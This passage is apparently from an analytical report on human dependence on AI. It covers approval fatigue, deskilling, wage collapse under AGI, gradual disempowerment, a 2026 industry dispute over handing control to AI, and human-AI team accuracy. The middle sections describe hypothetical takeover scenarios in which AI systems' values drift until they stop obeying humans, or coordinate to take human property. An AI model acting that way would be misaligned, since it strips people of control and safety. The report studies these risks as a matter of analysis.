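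Someone supervising an AI agent is in much the same position. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

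Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than the evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people checked badly, but did not test whether supervising agents had weakened their own skills. Inattention is much quicker to reverse than lost skill. Bainbridge noted that operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Half an hour would not restore a skill that someone had not used for years. People who supervise software agents also have an advantage over pilots, because they can often stop the agent and take time to think.

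### Why institutions find it harder to go back

An organisation can end up in Bainbridge's situation even if it plans carefully. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which staff and an automated checker look for errors together, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. It knows that unused skill fades, and it bears the full cost of every error it misses. With the weakest checker simulated, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors in normal times and 75% when the checker first failed. With the best one, it caught 99.3% in normal times but only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because it had stopped paying for routine practice. Ten periods into the failure, retraining had narrowed the gap between the two cases to about 6 percentage points, so this dependence is reversible if the organisation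 survives the first few periods.

Real organisations often pass some of the harm on to others, which gives them less reason to prepare. In a simulation with a mid-range checker, an organisation that bore 30% of the harm caught 23% of errors when the checker failed, compared with 50% for one that bore all of it. Competition also discourages preparation, because a firm that pays for unaided practice has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt the same pressure, and said that people who didn't use AI would fall behind those who did.

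Retraining also requires learners and teachers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that as agents take over most routine work, people may step in only for complex cases and serious failures. Beginners usually learn on routine work, so a firm could stop taking on trainees years before it noticed a shortage of experts. The paper proposes a system that would assign some tasks to people to help them learn.

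Some expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts can use it but can't fully write it down, so manuals are a poor substitute for it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists contextual judgement and the ability to step in when systems fail among the things organisations risk losing. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would not have.

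Organisations also redesign themselves around AI. Suppose an insurer cuts its claims department from 50 people to 5 because AI handles most claims. Even if those five remain excellent, they cannot do the work of 50, and the company may have set its prices and deadlines expecting claims to take minutes. To reverse this dependence, the insurer would have to hire people and change its promises to customers.

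### The cost of leaving a personal agent

Giving up an AI agent can be hard even for someone who has lost no skill. The personal agents that companies launched in 2026 can act through accounts the user connects, such as email. Someone who installed one yesterday can delete it and lose almost nothing. After a year, the agent may be paying bills, renewing insurance and answering routine messages. The user could do any of these tasks but may no longer know everything the agent handles. To stop using it, they would have to find and take over every task, withdraw the agent's access and recreate any records they couldn't export.

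Each account a user connects to an AI agent adds to the work of leaving it. It also makes the agent more useful, because an agent that can see both a calendar and a bank account can book a trip that fits both. A rival agent that could import the user's records would free them from the first company but leave them just as dependent on AI. To manage without any agent, they would need a list of everything the agent does, written so that a person could work from it.

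### Writing, calculators and electricity

Dependence on a technology can be worth having even when nobody could reverse it. People already depend on older inventions and mostly don't mind. Maggie Jackson notes in *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a collection of expert essays from Imagining the Digital Future, that humans have long used aids to thought, from stone tablets to smartphones. Rosalie Day writes in the same collection that smartphones have made map-reading obsolete and that most people have adapted, though with social drawbacks. Few people would give up writing in the hope of a better memory, and no modern city could do without electricity for long.

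This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself, but AI is broader than those inventions, which is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison with calculators. A calculator replaces one narrow skill and leaves people free to develop others. Park and colleagues think calculators are safe for roughly this reason, and point out that average mathematics scores in an international school test fell by only 5.6% over two decades. They also simulated people with two skills who put the time AI saved them on one skill into the other. Total capability rose modestly while AI was good at only one of the skills, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both.

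AI also differs from writing and calculators in who controls it. Nobody can switch off writing, and a calculator still works after its maker goes bankrupt. But many AI services run on their suppliers' computers, so the suppliers can change the price or withdraw access. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that economic power is becoming concentrated and that pressure from employers and markets is making AI use less of a choice. Electricity is a closer comparison, since most households can't choose another grid. People can live with that partly because regulators supervise the suppliers, engineers know how to restore power and hospitals keep generators. AI models that people can download and run themselves could provide a similar backup.

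Unlike electricity, AI also produces output that people have to check. Ghosh and colleagues observe that spreadsheets displayed their formulas and search engines offered sources to compare, while chatbots combine the intermediate steps into a single answer. Mitchell and colleagues object to the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. The comparison with calculators works better when a machine can check the result, as with a mathematical proof written in Lean. In most other work, checking the AI requires the skill that people are losing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as a scarce resource and human expertise as something that can decay.

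### Signs that an observer can check

The best evidence that an institution could manage without AI is that it regularly does so. Gan and Gan describe how American rules require this kind of practice in other fields. To keep active status, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Practice is harder to verify when regulators only encourage it. The American aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but a 2016 audit found that the regulator was poorly placed to tell how often they did.

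An office could turn off its AI without warning and give staff a mix of sound work and work with planted errors to check. The test should also count false alarms, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 sound cases and 100 faulty ones would be enough to distinguish an organisation that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90%. That would be too few cases to detect the loss of skill over a single period.

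Counting the people who have recently passed an unaided test, and the trainees who are learning to do the work without AI, gives a better measure of the supply of trained people than counting all staff. The count also has to cover every role, because some roles can grow more slowly than others. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose by 59.8% and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 31.9%.

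A contract with a second AI supplier is weak evidence until the organisation has moved some real work to that supplier. The two suppliers may also fail together if they rely on the same data centres or the same faulty data.

Finally, an observer can compare how long recovery would take with how long the organisation can wait. In an example from Gan and Gan, an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and must wait four periods for new training to take effect. It must start with a skill level of at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to have enough until then. An organisation with less could pause the work or accept more false alarms. In their simulations, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker.

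Repeated drills would also show whether recovery is getting slower. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, people recover more slowly from disturbances as the tipping point approaches, although the model leaves out the random variation that would make this slowdown harder to detect in practice. If a hospital took two days to get back to normal in last year's drill and two weeks in this year's, it may be losing the ability to reverse its dependence, even if everything runs smoothly while the AI is on.

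## What happens when a whole society depends on AI

An insurer that can no longer handle claims without AI might recruit staff from a rival, or go bankrupt and leave its customers to another company. If AI runs a whole society's economy, government and army, that society may have no skilled outsiders to call on. Whether that would be a disaster depends on who makes the decisions by then, and whether they still have a reason to look after everyone else.

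### Barnett's two scenarios

In June 2023, in the thread that Colbourn started, Matthew Barnett described the future he thought most likely. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His scenario begins with AI improving without any jump much bigger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so researchers know roughly what is coming. Before AI becomes dangerous enough to take over, governments pass laws that let them monitor computing power and software. AI companies spend billions of dollars on safety to pass audits and win public trust. People let AI into important management roles only once they are very comfortable with it. Training mostly produces AI systems that are friendly to humans, and the flaws that auditors miss are usually slight.

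Competition then pushes people to automate almost every job, including management, which gives AI effective control of the world. No AI system rebels in this scenario, and humans never decide to hand over the world. Wages fall nearly to zero and humans retire. Some live on the capital they own, and a large welfare state supports the rest. Inequality is very high, but the vast majority of people are materially better off than in 2023. AI remains in control, and Barnett adds only that history has not yet ended.

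A month earlier, Barnett had written a darker version, in which AI's share of economic output rises from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years. Humans retire and give up real power but keep their titles. At first, almost all AI systems are willing to work for humans, although their values differ slightly from what humans want. Those values then drift through environmental pressures and cultural evolution, until the AI systems stop obeying humans and follow other rules. Humans end up disempowered or extinct, possibly within years or decades.

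The two versions are much the same until humans retire. After that, the outcome depends on whether slight flaws stay slight once humans can no longer correct them. Barnett put the probability of the darker version below 50%, mainly because it involves no major deception, so people could ask AI to predict the drift and suggest remedies. He recognized that this could fail if there were no remedy, if only a superintelligence could find one and did so too late, or if people ignored the advice or failed to coordinate on it.

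Barnett predicted that people would grow more comfortable with AI, and this is already visible in software. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Barnett's assumption about safety looks less well supported. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

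### Why wages could fall almost to zero

Average wages have risen over two centuries of automation, because machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be different. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including any new ones. His argument starts from a standard equation for economic output:

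Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and railways. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

AI that can do any job counts as labour, so it adds to L. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and AI makes the workforce 100 times larger. If capital and technology stayed the same, the wage would fall by 84%. If capital also grew 100-fold, the wage would not change. The short-run result therefore depends on whether AI multiplies faster than the equipment it works with. Barnett thinks it might, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task.

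In the long run the problem is land and energy, which investment cannot expand indefinitely. If land accounts for a tenth of production, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.3, growing both labour and capital 100-fold cuts the wage by 37%. Technology would have to improve by about 58% to make up for this. Barnett finds it plausible that technology will do so for many years, in which case wages would rise before they fell. But productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must eventually slow. Wages would then fall towards the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than a human needs for food.

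Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that the work it guarantees might not pay enough to live on. His model leaves out jobs where customers insist on a human, which could keep some wages up for as long as the customers have money.

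### Gradual disempowerment

People who lose their wages could also lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them could function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

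In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If companies stopped needing that work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make things for humans.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. If taxes came mainly from AI profits, and AI ran surveillance and the armed forces, a government would not need its citizens for money or security. It might also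 be able to predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the state.

Cultures have depended on people to pass them on, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI can now create and spread ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and this argument about culture is the most speculative part of their case.

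Each loss makes the others more likely. A company that replaces its workers with AI has more money to lobby for rules that favour AI, much as the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. State support for everyone who has lost their wages can also backfire, because people come to depend on the state just as it is losing its reasons to listen to them. The process can start before AI can do the work, because people who expect a job to disappear have little reason to train for it.

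Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy while AI makes a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI can make more profitable use of the land, energy and raw materials they depend on.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see that they are losing influence might organise against AI, and Jedlička thinks major social conflict is a real possibility. Beliefs about AI could change events before the technology does, just as customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

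He is right that the scenario contains too little resistance, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that hold back on AI to lose out to those that don't. A strike also works only while someone needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how influence disappears, people would have the best chance of resisting early, when they have the least visible reason to.

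### Could people live like retirees?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people could do very well without wages, because they can also live on investments, rent and government transfers, and full automation would make all three provide far more income. They write for Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They point out that rich countries' spending on social programmes has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. They also cite child labour, which declined as machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages.

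Their most striking example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They admit that people who own almost nothing could suffer, but they consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

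In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that most oil states have treated their people much worse than Qatar treats its citizens. He argues that the exceptions tended to arise where citizens could credibly challenge the state, which automated repression could prevent. The comparison with Qatar also assumes that the workers never gain power. In the case of child labour, parents themselves often decided to stop sending their children to work.

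In the discussion beneath Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett compared humans to retirees, who live comfortably on savings, investments and pensions without working. Everyone else could easily overpower retirees and take their property, but the law protects them. He argues that the law could also protect humans from AI systems that are collectively much stronger.

Whether this analogy holds depends on why the young don't confiscate old people's property. Young people expect to retire one day, and most of them care about their parents. They would also find it hard to organise against a large group that votes and already owns a great deal.

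An AI system does not grow old, but newer models will overtake it, so it might favour a general rule protecting anyone who falls behind. But AI systems could adopt such a rule for one another and leave humans out, much as European settlers in the Americas respected each other's title deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there.

Developers can try to train AI to care about people, which could be a counterpart to the affection people feel for retirees. If they succeeded and the care lasted, humans might be safer than pensioners are today. But Barnett's two scenarios differ on whether it would last, and the example of retirees can't settle that.

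Coordination is harder to judge. Thousands of copies of one model might coordinate easily, but systems working for rival companies might not. AI systems that gained from trade and investment would also have a reason not to take human property, because doing so would set a precedent that stronger systems could later use against them. Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, doubted that any law would bind a superintelligence, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used a law to keep humans out of their habitat. That comparison is a little unfair, since humans would write the first laws and could train AI to follow them. Still, of the three reasons that protect retirees, only the difficulty of coordinating might protect humans if that training failed, and it weakens as AI systems get better at working together.

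The analogy would work better if a few humans controlled the AI, because they would have parents and friends among the people they supported, although they might never expect to need support themselves. Trammell and Ho (2026) observe in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled and destitute as well as the elderly. So humans can sustain support for people who produce little, but here the donors are also human and the recipients can vote.

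### What happened to the aristocracy

Both sides also compare humans to the landowning aristocracy, which lost most of its power in the Industrial Revolution. Barnett notes that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the whole economy was growing. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* is more pessimistic, because aristocrats began the period owning most of the capital and controlling politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had minor influence at best. The new wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and much of it went to newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. People today could try to avoid holding the wrong assets by buying shares in everything, but index funds mostly track established companies, and the fastest growth may happen elsewhere.

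One commenter on the essay replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty, and pointed out that we notice the families that survived. The example is good evidence that a class can lose power while owning most of the capital, but much weaker evidence about whether its members stay rich, since that varied so much from country to country.

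Turner raised the related problem that AI might earn a higher return on capital than humans. Suppose humans own 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year on it, while AI systems control the other 10% and earn 10%. If both reinvest everything, after 50 years humans are more than 11 times richer, but their share of capital has fallen to 47%. Humans could keep up by hiring AI to manage their money, provided that it worked entirely in their interest, so the argument from property again depends on AI being loyal.

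### Comfort, control and survival

Much of this debate fails to distinguish whether people live comfortably, whether they could still change society's direction, and whether they survive. Barnett and colleagues argue mainly that people would live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose the ability to change society's direction, and could eventually lose their comfort and their lives as a result. In Colbourn's thread, a commenter called aogara asked Barnett how long any group of humans could still change the direction of civilisation in his scenario, which is a separate question from whether they would have high pensions.

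Some people who build AI expect humanity to survive but lose control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who sees no alternative to permanent human disempowerment once superintelligence arrives. He does not prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying, which is what he fears most. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a future in which everyone is comfortable but a ruling caste is locked in place. It argues that such a society would be static and stifle ambition, and that the powerful would have less incentive to care about people, making a slow catastrophe more likely.

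Barnett is less troubled by a peaceful loss of power. He suggests that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and compares them to children, whom we allow to grow up and pursue their own goals. If he is right, human control may not be worth much for its own sake. But even people who care only about comfort have a good reason to keep it as insurance, because without it they would have to hope that every later decision about their income and safety went their way. In a passage that Drago quotes, Barnett himself does not rule out that humans could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

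Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people. A universal basic income gives the least control of the main government schemes, because the state pays out cash and citizens influence the capital only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" gives citizens their own shares. At the extreme, each citizen would own some equipment and could switch it off, which would work like a strike in an economy that no longer needs labour. Trammell and Ho admit that this idea might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly. But it would address the weakness of the retiree's position, which is having no work to withhold.

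### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. If AI were also better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would, in their view, be irrational or even unethical.

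Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

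Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if giving up that control would be more efficient. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control without substantially changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

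His distinction is sensible. A city that leaves all its driving to AI can still vote to reverse the decision, as long as people run the council and enough of them can drive. But in Barnett's first scenario, AI ends up in control because people let it complete one task after another, including management, and nobody ever has to vote for AI to govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position could still pass laws, but it would have to ask AI what effects those laws would have.

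Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry have already accepted such a future. He called this the "silent consensus" in an October lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Jedlička's point about banks applies here too, because if the people building AI believe that humans can't keep control, they may put less effort into making that possible.

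The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the opposite position on 30 November, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister’s Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants other countries to agree to. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

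These guardrails would help most against AI systems that malfunction or disobey. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, in which every system does what its owner asks but people still lose influence. To detect this, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A government could start collecting those figures while its taxes still come mostly from people.

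## Whether a person with AI does better than AI alone

The easiest way to keep up with AI is to work with it. If people can improve on an AI system's results, the two together can match or beat the best AI without any change to the brain. Otherwise, the only way left to keep pace is to change the human. So the first test is whether T − A, the team's result minus the AI's, is above zero. Researchers often report T − H instead, the team's gain over the unaided person, which is usually positive with a good tool even if the user only makes the AI's result worse.

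### Two conditions for adding value

A person can improve on an AI's answers only if they know something the AI does not. A nurse might know that a patient understates his drinking, or a programmer might know that a customer hates a certain layout. The person and the AI must also be able to tell when the person is right, because otherwise they will replace the AI's good answers as well as its bad ones.

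Suppose an AI answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the person is right on 70% of the questions the AI gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 10% × 30%, or 3%, of the questions, so a team that always picked the right answer when either member had it would score 97%. But if the team used the person's answer on a random fifth of the questions and the AI's on the rest, it would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%, or 86%, which is lower than the AI's score alone.

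| AI alone | Person alone | Team with perfect selection | Team with random overriding | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 97% | 86% | 7% | 27% |
| 99% | 70% | 99.7% | 93.2% | 0.7% | 29.7% |

Perfect selection removes 70% of the AI's errors in both rows, which could save many lives in a large hospital system, but selecting well is harder with the stronger AI. With the weaker AI, overriding reduces errors if the person is more than 3.9 times as likely to override when only they are right as when only the AI is right (27 divided by 7). With the stronger AI, that ratio must be more than 42.

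The assumption that the person's and the AI's errors are independent is also generous, since questions an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the person could answer only 30% of the questions the AI missed, accuracy would rise from 90% to 93% at most, even if the pair always chose the right answer when either of them had it.

People can still help an AI that is better than they are at a task, at least if the AI decides when to consult them. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI classify images, a task at which the AI was better. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the team beat the AI alone. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained nothing from delegating, because they misjudged their own ability.

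### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of humans working with machines that were overtaking them. Garry Kasparov, then the top-ranked player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with both players allowed to consult a computer. They drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers cancelled out one of his main advantages by handling the tactical calculation for both players.

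That match compared one team with another. A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 was a better test because people could enter with any combination of players and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs using three machines at once won. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions. They had little chess knowledge to add, so they succeeded mostly by meeting the second condition, knowing when and how far to trust each machine.

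The advantage of having a human shrank as the programs improved. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a leading example of human–machine teamwork in *Average Is Over* (2013), but that November he wrote on his blog that a turning point might be near. In a 2014 tournament, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*, human–machine teams won 53 games and programs on their own won 42. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 28 and drew the rest. AlphaZero had acquired the long-range judgement that older programs lacked and people had been supplying.

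By about the end of the 2010s, a human partner no longer helped a computer play chess, though nobody can date the change exactly. Licklider's "fairly long interim" had lasted roughly twenty years in chess. Chess is an imperfect guide to other work because perfect play probably leads to a draw. In top correspondence events, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, and a human can't improve on a result that is already the best possible. Science and business have no such limit, so people may be able to contribute for longer in those fields.

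In some games, top humans still outperform AI. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players. A top player would presumably still improve any team at that difficulty, as Kasparov would have improved any chess team in 1990.

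### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on teams. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference in standard deviations to allow comparison between experiments with different scoring.

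On average, the human-AI teams did better than the humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Someone who cared only about the measured result should usually have used the better of the two alone.

The average combines tasks with very different results. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 where people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine work that an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

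Relative skill mattered even more. Teams gained 0.46 when the human was the better of the two and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, illustrate both outcomes:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Perfect selection, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
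| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

With the birds, people captured most of the possible gain, but with the reviews they made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The 88% in the last column is also rather misleading, because people's 55% is barely better than tossing a coin. Where people were right and the AI was wrong, most of their answers would have been lucky guesses, and no one could have known which of those guesses to choose over the AI's answers.

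Designers often try to improve selection by having the AI explain itself. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats explanation as the first step toward mutual adaptation and then a shared understanding between person and machine. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, however, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Dividing the work in advance, so that each partner does only what it is better at, might help more, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have arisen by chance.

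These experiments used AI that is now very old, and many of the participants were online workers with little at stake. They also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. Their averages are therefore a poor guide to 2026. The pattern by relative skill is more worrying for anyone who hopes that people working with AI will keep up with AI alone, because AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, each of those tasks has moved from the group where teams gain to the group where they lose.

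### Doctors and diagnosis

In a more recent test with trained professionals, Goh and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. The median was 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

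The gap between AI and doctors is now larger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* on 22 October. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

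This comparison tested MAI-DxO alone (A) and doctors alone (H), but not doctors working with MAI-DxO (T), so it can't show whether a hospital should have a doctor review the system's diagnoses. If the doctors' and the AI's errors were independent, choosing the correct diagnosis whenever either had it would raise accuracy to about 89% on both sets of cases, so review could help. But for review to raise accuracy on the hard cases, a doctor would have to be almost nine times as likely to overrule the AI when only the doctor was right as when only the AI was right. The study also left out the specialists to whom a generalist would normally refer such a patient, and its simulated patients couldn't be physically examined.

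Pooling many opinions gives a more hopeful result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and machines made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out. Pooling satisfies the second condition without requiring any doctor to judge when to overrule a machine, since the rule for combining the answers determines which one is selected.

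How long pooling keeps working depends on how accurate the AI becomes. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, people are each right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the AI's answer are 9 to 1, and each person who disagrees divides those odds by 7/3. If nobody sides with the AI, it takes three dissenters to make the opposite answer more likely, or six if the AI is right 99% of the time. Fewer people may be needed in diagnosis, because there are many possible wrong answers and people who agree are therefore less likely to agree on a mistake. Even so, if a hospital needs about six doctors to correct one AI, the correction may not be worth the expense.

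### How advice erodes independent knowledge

Pooling also requires people to think for themselves, and AI advice makes that less likely. In an earlier study, *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), Fügener and colleagues had people classify images with and without an AI's advice. With advice, individuals were more accurate on average, but their answers were more alike and they had less "unique human knowledge", meaning knowledge that the AI lacks.

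The person in the earlier example, working alone, gets 70 of 100 questions right, including 7 of the 10 that the AI misses. If they see the AI's answer first and adopt it nine times out of ten, whatever the question, their score rises to 88. But they now correct fewer than one of the AI's ten errors, and correcting those errors was the reason for having a person there. Anyone who measured only the person's accuracy would miss this loss and conclude that the advice was helping.

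These people may still have had the knowledge but stopped using it, so the effect is immediate and separate from the slower loss of skill through lack of practice. The damage is greatest in groups. When Fügener and colleagues simulated group decisions using their experimental data, groups of people who had received AI advice were far less effective than groups who had not. The researchers found that tailoring the advice to each person helped. A simpler safeguard would be to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, though this would take up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

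### Where people still improve the work

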